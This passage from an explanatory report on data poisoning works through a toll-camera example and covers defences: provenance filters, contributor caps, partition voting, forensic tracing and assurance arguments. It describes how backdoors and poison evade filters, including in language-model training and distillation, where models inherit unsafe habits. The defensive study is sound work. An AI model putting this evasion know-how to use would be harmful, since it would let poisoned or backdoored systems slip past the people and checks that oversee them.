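Trusted images are expensive, so the paper also describes a version that works without them. This version randomly splits each device's data into a training half and an evaluation half. When it tests a device, it must remove that device's data from both halves.

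A small simulation shows why a suspect source should be removed from the evaluation data as well as the training data. It used 200 honest points from two classes, with the true boundary at about 0, and 30 mislabelled points from one compromised source. The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the source from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent because the evaluation half still contained the source's wrong labels. Removing the source from the evaluation half as well, which requires provenance to identify its points, raised accuracy from 82 to 93 per cent, and the filter caught the source.

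The main experiments tested the version with trusted data on simple two-class problems, where random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for one type of poison.

| Compromised devices | 10 points per device, no defence | 10 points per device, filtered | 50 points per device, no defence | 50 points per device, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.44% | 80.18% | 85.79% | 83.43% |
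| 20% | 50.14% | 75.36% | 62.09% | 72.84% |
| 40% | 50.00% | 67.23% | 50.00% | 73.84% |
| 60% | 50.00% | 57.09% | 50.00% | 72.79% |
| 70% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 56.29% |

The filter often helped a great deal, but it generally weakened as the attacker controlled more devices, and it achieved little or nothing when 70 per cent were compromised. In one case, with 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the filtered model scored 83.43 per cent, below the undefended model's 85.79. This is probably because the rule drops a source if the model improves at all without it, so chance differences can remove honest devices. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such false alarms can be very harmful. The filter also required a large trusted set. With 1,000 training points, it needed at least 120 trusted points to outperform no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection.

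The authority would struggle to test cameras one by one. Each supplies so few images that its effect on accuracy would probably be smaller than the normal variation between training runs, and testing all 2,000 cameras would take 2,000 extra runs. Testing the inventory's 100 batches of 20 cameras is more realistic. At seven and a half hours a run, that takes 750 hours, or about a month on one machine, and less if several machines share the work. The authority should drop a batch only if leaving it out improves accuracy repeatedly across several runs.

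### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

The 2017 filter is designed to counter an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. In the experiments, every device was either entirely honest or entirely dishonest, and the researchers left collusion between sources to future work.

The haulier with the yellow stickers would evade such a filter. Camera 812 might send 45 ordinary images and five staged ones, and the trusted images contain no stickered lorries. Dropping the camera would therefore not raise accuracy, and might lower it slightly because the model would lose 45 useful images.

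Like Dahme's flipped labels, a targeted error may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The authority could adapt the provenance filter to compare accuracy for lorries alone, but this would still miss the stickers.

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González used poisoned data to raise a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate between sixes and nines from 12 to 25 per cent. They then stopped the attack by discarding any new example whose label the current model gave a probability below 10 per cent. They expected attackers to respond with subtler, more persistent poison. A strict threshold also makes it harder for the model to adapt to real change, which is the purpose of retraining.

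Filtering individual examples by their text can fail badly too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several text filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless training examples mixed together. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

When a source fails a test, the authority should set its data aside and investigate. Data from a camera on a foggy mountain pass might lower accuracy on trusted images from sunny lowland roads, but dropping it would make the model worse in fog. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for images and text, also cautions that filtering can remove more data from some sources than others, and that removal is not proof of malice.

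### Poison that looks like drift

Monthly retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a broad family of methods that limit how far each update can move a model. They proved that no method in this family can guarantee that the model's excess error will shrink towards zero if an attacker poisons a constant share of the rounds with changes that look like natural shifts. Any limit strict enough to block the poison also blocks genuine changes in the data.

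Rare attacks are easier to handle, even large ones, but a sudden jump between two model versions can come from either a poisoned month that damaged a good model or a clean month that improved a bad one. Hu and Duan resolve this ambiguity by comparing two successive updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier months. Their guarantee holds only if the total number of poisoned rounds stays fixed no matter how long retraining continues.

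Provenance adds information that their theory doesn't use. New vehicles or bad weather may explain a jump in April that comes from cameras all over the network, but if the jump comes from 15 cameras along one haulier's route, the authority knows where to send an engineer.

### Filtering live web traffic

*WAPP* (2026) tests trust filtering on a web application firewall, a program that screens requests before they reach a website. The firewall learns from live traffic what normal requests look like and blocks everything else. Without trust filtering, on a login field with 990 harmless training requests, about two poisoned requests (0.2 per cent) let through a sixth of the test attacks, and about five (0.5 per cent) let through half.

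The study's filter combines seven signals and needs no initial trusted data. Some signals concern origin, such as a rule that the firewall learns nothing about a page until at least 50 different IP addresses have used it. Others concern the request itself, such as whether an existing rule set flagged it as an attack. The strictest signal allows a special character in a field only if at least 90 per cent of the observed values contain it. On a simulated dataset, using all seven signals raised a resilience score from 53 to 90 per cent. The score is based on how many attacks got through and how many learned rules the poison had contaminated.

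Most of the gain came from the character rule rather than from provenance. Used alone, the character rule raised the score to 74 per cent, while requiring a minimum number of addresses raised it to 57 per cent and capping requests per address did not raise it at all. The character rule still blocked a simulated attacker who met the requirements on origin by spreading requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours. But it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate logins in one test and every legitimate comment in another.

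Internet addresses are a weak form of identity because an attacker can easily get more of them. Extra identities are much harder to get when each one requires a toll camera with a key locked in its chip. Chatbot accounts probably fall in between, depending on how much effort it takes to open one.

Provenance can also help a user decide whether to use an outside dataset. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research agents that audited where datasets came from still used a poisoned one in 40 per cent of runs, about 46 per cent less often than agents that did no audit.

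### A cap on each contributor

If the server enforces a cap of 50 images per camera, 10 compromised cameras control 500 of the month's 100,000 images, or 0.5 per cent. Without enforcement, a single camera that sent 5,000 images would control about 4.8 per cent of the data (5,000 of 104,950).

The authority should apply the cap to the final training set as well as to uploads. When the June team reused an old batch because it contained rare lorries, the 20 cameras in that batch got extra influence on June's model without sending anything new. Signed records let the training script count each camera's images across all months and stop if any camera exceeds its limit.

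Even a small percentage of poisoned data can be dangerous, since some backdoors need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the poison in a language model's training text. An attacker could still plant a backdoor by supplying 287 million poisoned tokens, because about 287,000 would get through the filter. Even the full 287 million would make up only 0.00029 per cent of the text.

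With a cap, the authority therefore knows how much data an attacker can control, but not how much that data can affect the model. To bound the effect, the authority has to change how it trains the model.

### A vote among 100 models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Suppose the authority permanently assigns each camera to one of 100 groups and trains one model per group, using the 1,000 images that the group's 20 cameras together supply each month. For a particular vehicle, 70 models predict "lorry" and 30 predict "car".

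In the worst case, a compromised camera completely controls the model trained on its group, but it can't affect the other 99. If 19 compromised cameras sit in 19 different groups, they can switch at most 19 votes. That would bring the result to 51 against 49, and "lorry" would still win. A twentieth camera could force a tie. The general formula is

tolerable groups = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

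where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by 2 is there because each switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. Here the result is at least 19.

The authority only sees the votes after any attack has happened, but the argument also works in reverse. If the authority observes 70 votes to 30 and at most 19 cameras are compromised, then honest data from those cameras would have produced the same winner. This holds for any kind of poison, including unknown kinds. The winner can still be wrong, because 70 honest models can all be wrong about a muddy bus. The assurance case also has to justify the assumption that no more than 19 cameras are compromised.

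According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. The guarantee depends on the vote margin for the stickered lorry, which cannot be inferred from a comfortable margin on ordinary lorries.

### Grouping by camera or by image

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a group by hashing the image. The hash depends only on that image, so an attacker cannot move other people's images between groups by adding or removing data. This method gives a guarantee against a certain number of poisoned images but loses the per-camera guarantee. Camera 812's 50 images would land in about 40 of the 100 groups by chance, and in up to 50 if the attacker chose images with suitable hashes. One camera could then influence more than the 20 models needed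 to tie or overturn a vote of 70 to 30.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups by contributor instead. It addresses federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, and one malicious device can poison any number of its own examples. The method assigns each device to a group by hashing a user ID that cannot change after registration. One test spread images of handwritten digits over 1,000 devices in 500 groups and assumed that 100 devices were malicious. The vote was provably correct and unaffected by the poisoning for 81 per cent of the test images.

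Guarantees are weaker for harder tasks, because each model learns from a small part of the data and the votes are closer. Using groups of images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test answers for handwritten digits even if more than 500 images were added or removed. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

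The number of groups involves a trade-off that Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, help to explain. They proved that merging all sources into one pool and then applying a robust training method cannot guarantee success, however much data there is. Keeping the sources separate can, if fewer than half of them are corrupt. Their bound has the form

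excess error ≤ 2 s(all honest data) + 6α s(data from one source),

where α is the share of corrupt sources and s is a margin of error that shrinks as the amount of data in the brackets grows. Adding more cameras does not shrink the second term, but collecting more images from each one does.

Putting 20 cameras in a group gives each model 1,000 images instead of 50, but one compromised camera can then spoil the data from the other 19. Nineteen compromised cameras, each in a different group, are less than 1 per cent of the network but could control 19 per cent of the groups. The theorem also assumes that all honest sources produce the same kind of data, which is not true of a motorway camera and a village one.

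### Keeping the groups separate in a retraining pipeline

A vote among 100 models protects the authority only if nothing else connects them. Monthly retraining creates several connections:

- If all 100 April models start from the weights of a single March model, poison from March reaches every group. Each group needs its own line of models, going back to a starting point that the authority trusts.
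- The provisional labels create the same problem if one model produces them for all the cameras.
- Each camera has to stay in its group every month. A compromised camera that moved from group to group would eventually influence many of the model lines.
- The public image collection must not go into every group, unless the authority is prepared to assume that it is clean.
- A labeller who works on images from every camera can poison all 100 groups, so the authority would have to assign each labeller to a few groups.

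Even then, the guarantee would not cover a break-in that compromised an entire labelling firm. Firm B labels 40 per cent of the batches, so intruders there could control 40 votes, twice the 20 they would need to switch to tie a vote of 70 to 30.

If the authority trusts the images but not the labels, Levine and Feizi offer a stronger method. Each model learns from all the images but uses only the labels in its own part. For traffic signs, this raised the guarantee from 20 added or removed images to 176 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on such guarantees by calculating the worst case from the models' inner workings.

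Researchers have also extended voting to language models, which can vote on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10 per cent of a preference dataset to make a small model mention a chosen target. For one target, the attack succeeded in 35.7 per cent of cases against a single model and in 1.49 per cent against a vote of 20 models. This result covers one attack and is not a guarantee, but it suggests that voting can protect better in practice than the worst-case formula implies.

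The authority would have to run 100 models instead of one, which may be too much computation for a roadside camera. It could run the vote on its server for a sample of vehicles and investigate whenever the result differs from that of the cameras' single model.

### Tracing an error back to its source

Suppose a toll officer notices that the June model classified a lorry with a yellow sticker as a car. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-step method for tracing a single error like this back to the training images that caused it.

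1. Estimate how each training image affects the model's weights, and divide the images into two clusters with similar effects.
2. Make the model approximately forget one cluster, without a full retraining.
3. Show the model the stickered lorry again. If it is at least as confident in the answer "car" as before, that cluster did not cause the error, so set it aside as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining images and repeat until no more can be set aside.

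Working with clusters matters because a backdoor usually needs many poisoned samples, so removing any single one changes little. In reported tests of six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, on average, at least 98.4 per cent of the samples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of all poisoned samples.

The method produces a list of images, and the signed records identify the cameras that took them. Shan and colleagues stress that assigning blame requires accurate, tamper-resistant provenance data. They also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker crafts an error so that the method implicates an innocent contributor, and they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

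The figures may not carry over to the toll cameras. Jia and colleagues also found that *Poison Forensics* performs less well when the training data is unbalanced, which is likely on a road with far more cars than buses. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts tracing to training spread over many devices.

Other tools trace an error directly to a contributor. One approach is to make the model forget one contributor at a time and check whether the error disappears. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if just two contributors send the same poison, because removing either one leaves the other's copy in place, so neither appears responsible. The 2017 provenance filter also leaves out one source at a time, so the same poison sent through two or more cameras could probably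 evade it too.

UTrace instead measures whether training on an example pushes the weights in the direction that makes the observed error more likely. A duplicate elsewhere does not change this measurement. UTrace scores each contributor by averaging the results for only its few most suspicious examples, so 45 ordinary images from a camera can't mask five staged ones. It also stores compressed measurements during training, so investigators can trace an error after a contributor has deleted the original data. The method assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious, and its main experiments had only 10 contributors, compared with the authority's 2,000 cameras.

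### Rollback and retraining without the source

Once the authority knows the source, it can roll back to a model trained before the poisoned data arrived, as in the recall after the break-in at Firm B. The older model may be less accurate on current traffic.

The authority then has to retrain without the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch fails if investigators have identified only part of the poison, because the rest reintroduces the trigger. Provenance gives the authority a margin for error. If tracing finds 30 staged images from camera 812, the authority can remove everything the camera has ever sent, including any staged images that the tracing missed. It loses some clean images, but at 50 a month the loss is small. This won't remove all the poison if the haulier also used a camera that nobody suspects, so the authority should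 test the retrained model on the original stickered lorry before releasing it.

For very large models, retraining may cost too much, and operators may prefer to remove the poison's effects from the existing model. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for when the operator knows only some of the poisoned examples. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for an earlier method. But *MUBox* (2025), which compares many such methods, found that their success against poison varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator has identified all the poisoned data.

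*Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can also slow the clean-up by crafting data that some forgetting methods take much longer to remove. The toll model is small enough to retrain instead. Retraining the March, April, May and June versions in order, at seven and a half hours each, would take about 30 hours.

### Models that learned from the poisoned model

Removing camera 812's images does not undo the poisoned model's effects on later training. Restarting from February's model avoids any backdoor in the starting weights, but the March model also produced provisional labels for the April images, and the labelling staff may have accepted some of its mistakes. The authority can relabel those images with February's model and have staff recheck every image on which the two models' labels differ.

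This problem is harder for chatbot operators, because later models may learn from millions of answers that the poisoned model wrote. Deleting all of those answers, using the record of which version wrote each one, is safer than deleting only those that look harmful, which may not be enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the output of models with an unsafe habit, and new models trained on the remainder could still acquire the habit.

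A provenance record is less useful for choosing among answers from models that nobody suspects of being poisoned. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) compared selecting generated text for retraining by the source a detector assigned to each passage with selecting it by a separate model's score. It found no stable difference in how much the later models deteriorated.

Some descendants may be outside the operator's control. If the road authority shared its March model with a neighbouring authority, which used the model to label its own images, the two authorities' inventories together can show which of the neighbour's models need retraining. Someone still has to notify the neighbour, and the neighbour has to do the retraining.

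## The assurance argument, premise by premise

On 1 May, the road authority has to decide whether to send April's model to its 2,000 cameras. Nobody there knows yet that intruders controlled Firm B's labelling system for two weeks in March. The authority wants to conclude that April's model is not poisoned, and its assurance case rests on six premises:

- (a) The record lists every input, including earlier models that supplied starting weights or labels.
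- (b) Every image and label came from an enrolled contributor.
- (c) Nothing changed between receipt and training.
- (d) The recorded code, running on the recorded platform, produced this model.
- (e) The model on the cameras is that model.
- (f) No enrolled contributor or labeller supplied enough harmful data to matter.

### The data: premises (a) to (c)

For (a), the authority can cite the platform's provenance record, the data bill of materials and the cameras' signed image records, which can include the hash of the model that proposed each label. Stokes and colleagues describe such records as a graph that an investigator can follow back from a model to its sources or forward from a source to its models.

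An undeclared input would make (a) false without any sign. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that checks signed evidence before a release, and ran it on the histories of public pipelines. The gate passed all 1,237 changes in which they had found outdated results, because the altered files were not on the lists it checked. The authority should therefore not rely on engineers to list inputs by hand. It can generate the list from the code's imports and run the training in a sandbox, so that a missing entry stops the run.

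The list also has to go back further than March. Suppose the first toll model started from a downloaded image-recognition model. NSA, CISA and FBI advise operators to ask the developer of such a model to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this even if the data contained poison that nobody had found. Premise (a) can therefore establish which model the authority started from, but not that that model was clean.

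Premise (b) rests on the key in each camera's chip, the server's refusal of unsigned or repeated images, and a personal code for each labeller. The public image collection is an exception because its photographers never enrolled. The authority can enrol the collection's publisher as the contributor of the copy it made on 12 January. That makes (b) true, but (f) must still cover the copy's contents.

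A more serious threat to (b) is an employee who can add public keys to the server's list and so register a nonexistent 2,001st camera. The authority can require two people to approve each new key, and it can regularly check the list against the cameras installed at the roadside. A stolen key is harder to rule out, although the image counter may reveal that a copied key is in use.

Premise (c) is literally false for every image, because the scripts crop and resize them all. The authority should instead claim that only reviewed scripts changed the images after receipt. The evidence for this is the hash taken when each image arrived, the signed manifest, and a final check as the training program reads the files. The agencies recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision, which makes an unsigned edit easy to notice.

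An employee who can both edit the data and sign the manifest could defeat all of these controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and approval by several people for any change to a dataset. With both in place, the employee would need an accomplice.

### The model: premises (d) and (e)

A SLSA Build Level 3 record and two-person review of the scripts support (d). However, the malicious TanStack packages also had accurate provenance, so a valid record does not rule out an attacker inside the job. A hash check cannot rule one out during training either because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, the weights change so often that there is no stable hash to compare them with. They want auditors to be able to repeat training runs exactly, but warn that saving a large model's full state at every step would probably take too much storage.

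The authority can respond with separate caches, a job without network access and attested hardware, whose assumptions then become part of the argument. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem", so presenting (d) as unconditional would overstate it.

For (e), each camera checks the signer, the version and every file just before it loads the model. The most likely gap arises without malice, when engineers quantise the model to fit the cameras and the converted model is no longer the one the authority tested. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, address the same problem for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector by rerunning the verification tests on the car's own hardware. The authority can likewise test its converted model on the cameras and then sign it.

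An intruder who controls a camera's software can skip the signature check. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking repeatedly that running models match their reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. If the cameras already report the hash of their onboard model with every image, the authority can do this with little extra work. But the report is trustworthy only if the chip itself computes the hash, because compromised software could send the expected one.

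### The contributors: premise (f)

None of the evidence so far supports (f). The authority has to rely on other measures for that, such as its cap of 50 images per camera, its relabelling of a random 5 per cent of images, camera inspections and tests of each batch's effect on the model.

Most of these controls would not catch the haulier's stickered cars. If five cameras each supply 50 pictures of them, no camera exceeds its cap, nobody has opened a camera's case, and the second labelling firm agrees that every vehicle is a car. If those 250 pictures are enough to create a backdoor, April's model contains one.

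The authority can make the attack harder by choosing the images unpredictably. Cinà and colleagues suggest randomising when and where an operator collects training data. Suppose 5,000 vehicles pass a camera each month and the camera selects 50 at random. A haulier who stages 100 extra passes would then get about one picture into the training set. Random selection works against staged scenes but not against tampering, because an attacker who controls the camera could choose the pictures.

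A vote among models trained on separate groups of cameras gives a guarantee only if the number of compromised cameras stays below a limit, which the authority cannot confirm from signatures and records. Filters offer weaker support, partly because few researchers had tested defences against attackers who know how the defence works, as Cinà and colleagues noted. The authority can therefore argue that (f) is likely, but it cannot establish it with provenance controls.

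### Why the conclusion needs (f)

Premises (a) to (e) would be true whether the five cameras photographed ordinary traffic or the haulier's stickered cars in April. The model would be clean in the first case and have a backdoor in the second, so these premises cannot establish that the model is clean, however strong the evidence for them. Tan and colleagues make the same point when they write that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

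Adding (f) does not quite complete the argument because, as worded, it covers the people and devices that supply data or labels but not the suppliers of software or models. The record could be correct even if an official library contains malicious code or the downloaded model already has a backdoor. The authority should extend (f) to software and model suppliers.

It also needs (f) for every earlier month, because April's model inherits March's weights. Suppose each month carries an independent 1 per cent chance that someone gets enough harmful data through. After 12 months, the chance that nobody has succeeded is about 89 per cent (0.99¹²), however good the records are. Some poison may fade with later training, but the authority cannot count on that. Firm B may already have made (f) false.

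### The eight routes against the controls

In the table, "closed" still means that the attacker has to fail a check if the stated condition holds. "Narrowed" means that the control stops some versions of the attack. "Traceable" means that it helps the authority find the source or the affected models afterwards, as Cinà and colleagues expect audit trails to do. Route 8 has two rows because the controls affect its two halves very differently.

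| Route | Hashing | Signing | SLSA records | Attested hardware | Data bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Poisoned input from a genuine contributor | Untouched | Traceable if each image keeps its camera's signed record | Untouched | Untouched | Traceable if entries name the cameras |
| 2. Forged or replayed input | Narrowed if the server rejects exact repeats | Closed if outsiders cannot use a camera's key and the server rejects unsigned and repeated records | Untouched | Untouched | Traceable if entries name the claimed camera |
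| 3. External data changed before download | Narrowed if the curator hashed the files before the change | Narrowed if the curator also signed the hashes | Untouched | Untouched | Traceable if entries give the source and date of the copy |
| 4. Dishonest labels | Traceable if the authority hashes each delivery separately | Traceable if each labeller signs | Untouched | Untouched | Traceable if entries name the labeller |
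| 5. Edits to stored data | Closed after the first hash if the intruder cannot replace the hashes | Closed after signing if the intruder cannot use the key | Narrowed if the verifier compares the data's hash with the signed one | Narrowed if the platform checks the files as training starts | Traceable if entries keep the original hashes |
| 6. Compromised code or dependency | Narrowed if the authority fixes the hash of every library | Narrowed if it accepts only expected signers | Narrowed if two honest people review each change | Narrowed if it measures every script and library | Traceable if it lists code versions |
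| 7. Compromised training platform | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed if the administrators are honest | Closed if the whole run stays inside and nobody breaks or opens the hardware | Untouched |
| 8. Swapped model | Closed if the cameras get the hash through a channel the attacker cannot alter | Closed if every camera checks signer, version and files | Closed if the cameras or a trusted release service check the training record | Closed if they accept only models from attested runs | Untouched |
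| 8. Poisoned starting model or labelling model | Untouched | Untouched | Traceable if the record lists the starting model | Traceable if each record links to the earlier ones | Traceable if it names both models |

In the three rows never rated higher than "traceable", the poison comes from someone or something the authority has chosen to trust. Combining controls does not change this.

### Two claims about April's model

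| Overstated | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| "We have verified the origin and integrity of all the data behind April's model, and we trained it on attested hardware. The model is therefore free of poisoning." | "Every image in April's training set came from an enrolled camera or from our January copy of the public collection, and every label came from an approved source. Only reviewed scripts changed the data after receipt. The recorded code trained the model from this data and from March's model, and our cameras run the result. If anyone discovers harmful data, we can identify the models that learned from it. We assume that no attacker can use our keys and that nobody has tampered with the training hardware. We do not claim that the images, the labels or March's model are harmless." |

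Firm B's report in July would not contradict any sentence on the right, but nobody could still believe the claim on the left. The authority could strengthen the right-hand claim by adding what it knows about (f), such as the cap on each camera and the result of the relabelling check. It should present these as separate measures, so that readers do not think they follow from the signatures.

### When last month's evidence still holds

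Repeating every check for May's model would be safe but expensive. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out when an operator may reuse an earlier result. Each check produces a signed record, and the record is valid for a new release if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone whom the operator's policy authorises for this check signed the record.
2. The rules for the check are the same as before, including its inputs, the maximum age of a result and the list of people who may sign.
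3. The new model has the same use, setting and level of risk.
4. The record covers exactly the declared inputs, and their hashes match those of the new release.
5. The result has not expired.
6. The check passed.

In May, the two-person review of the cropping script is still valid if the script has not changed. February's data centre inspection could remain valid for a year if the policy allows it. April's accuracy test fails condition 4 because May's weights have a different hash, and the manifest check and the relabelling sample fail in the same way.

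The authority will therefore save less than the study's figures suggest. In the public pipelines, 71 per cent of changes did not require rerunning any step, whereas monthly retraining replaces both the data and the weights.

In this design, a planner program selects which checks to run. A separate gate program works out the required checks from the policy, regardless of what the planner selects. The gate is fail-closed, meaning that it holds the release if any required check lacks a valid record. As a precaution, the planner reruns every required check if a changed file is not on any check's list.

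The researchers tested the gate against nine manipulations and faults. In one, somebody edited a failed privacy result to read as a pass, and in another the model team signed its own robustness test. The full gate held back eight of the nine releases, compared with three for a gate that only verified signatures and one for a gate that trusted the planner. The release that got through depended on an undeclared input. Because the same researchers designed both the gate and the tests, the score mainly shows which rule catches which fault, not how often real attackers would fail.

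Undeclared inputs matter especially for assurance because they affect the tests. Outdated results made up 4.9 per cent of those reused from evaluation steps, compared with 2.0 per cent of those reused from data preparation. The share of changes after which an outdated result was reused rose from 3.3 to 13.2 per cent when the researchers counted changes to the software environment, such as a new library version.

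One remedy is to rerun a random share ρ of the reused checks. If an undeclared input affects the result in n releases, the chance that it goes undetected is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With a 10 per cent share and 12 monthly releases, that is 28 per cent. In the replayed histories, rerunning 10 per cent of reused steps and declaring each missing input when it was found prevented at most 22 per cent of cases of outdated reuse, far fewer than automatically listing imported code from the start.

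The six conditions help much less with (f). Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that authorised signers report what they measured, so if the policy let a labelling firm sign a report on its own quality, a false report would pass. Even accurate evidence about contributors goes out of date quickly, because a camera that recorded ordinary traffic in March can be used to photograph a staged scene in April.

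New information can also undermine old evidence without changing any hashes. When Firm B reports the break-in, its signed quality reports for March still meet all six conditions. The authority has to remove Firm B from the list of authorised signers, which makes the old reports fail condition 2. But the gate runs only at release, and June's model is already on the cameras. Whenever the authority revokes a signer, it should rerun the gate on any model still in use.

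### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which may well not include a toll classifier. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires such systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components.

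The paragraph does not distinguish tampering from authentic poisoned input. Ben, the dishonest labeller, has an authorised account, and the haulier only drives cars along a public road. A narrow reading would exclude both, since neither is clearly an unauthorised party exploiting a vulnerability. But the sentence on data poisoning does not specify who carries out attacks on the training data, so a broader reading would include Ben and the haulier. That reading fits the paragraph's purpose better, though the wording does not establish which is correct.

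Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a camera whose wrong provisional labels train the next model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses such feedback loops as a natural cause of changing data, separate from attacks. But a chatbot user who deliberately rewards false answers is attacking through a feedback loop, so an operator would be wise to consider that case under both paragraphs.

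Operators still have some time to prepare. *Article 15*, an unofficial online guide to the Act, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I.

### What the US and allied guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI comes closer to making this distinction. It recommends hashes, signatures and provenance records to protect data, and separately recommends anomaly detection and data cleaning before every training run. An operator who followed all of it would address tampering and at least some authentic poison.

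However, the guidance's wording blurs the two. Its chapter on poisoning is titled "Maliciously modified data", although nobody modified the haulier's pictures. It also lists integrity checks among the ways to detect poisoned samples, but these work only if someone altered the samples after they were first hashed. The definition of data integrity it quotes covers both how trustworthy the data is and whether it has changed in transit.

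Another recommendation is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model loses the poisoned behavior. This can reduce general damage, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it works poorly against backdoors.

### How NIST classifies the attacks

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's aims and by what the attacker controls, regardless of whether the attacker had permission to contribute. One of its examples closely resembles authentic poisoned input. Industrial plant operators retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while they collect this data, and the detector then learns to ignore a real attack.

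The mitigations NIST lists for backdoors include cleaning the data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model and using certified training methods. NIST lists provenance attestation for the other two kinds of data poisoning, but not for backdoors. It also notes that data cleaning works best when the attacker controls a large share of the data and is less effective against stealthy attacks. The NIST text is the most useful of the official texts for an assurance case because it gives no reason to assume that a signed dataset is clean.

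### AMLAS and the missing published case

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It supplies argument templates that a developer fills in with evidence. The data template covers whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a log records how the developer collected and processed it.

A poisoned dataset could meet all four criteria. The haulier's pictures show real roads and have correct labels, and a few hundred extra cars would hardly affect balance or completeness. AMLAS calls for verification data gathered by testers with an "adversarial mindset", but its examples are difficult conditions such as fog and low light. In the worked example, the developers start from the weights of a model for an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar, without considering whether that model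 might contain a backdoor. AMLAS is a safety method rather than a security one, so these gaps are limits of its scope more than mistakes.

Paterson and colleagues also leave retraining largely to future work. Their method repeats the deployment stage at each update and calls for monitoring throughout a system's life, but they still plan to extend it to continuous assurance.

No published assurance case appears to use provenance as evidence that a model is free of poisoning, though companies may have written confidential ones. The nearest published work is by Stokes and colleagues, whose provenance graph lets an operator verify that authenticated data, software and earlier models went into a final model. That would support much of (a) to (d), but it does not address whether an authenticated contributor sent harmful data.

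Complete safety arguments for learned components are publicly available. Paterson and colleagues cite one for a wildfire alert system, built around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. An operator could extend this argument by treating poisoning as a possible cause of a missed fire. Premises (a) to (e) would support the claims about data and training, and (f) would be a separate claim with its own evidence.
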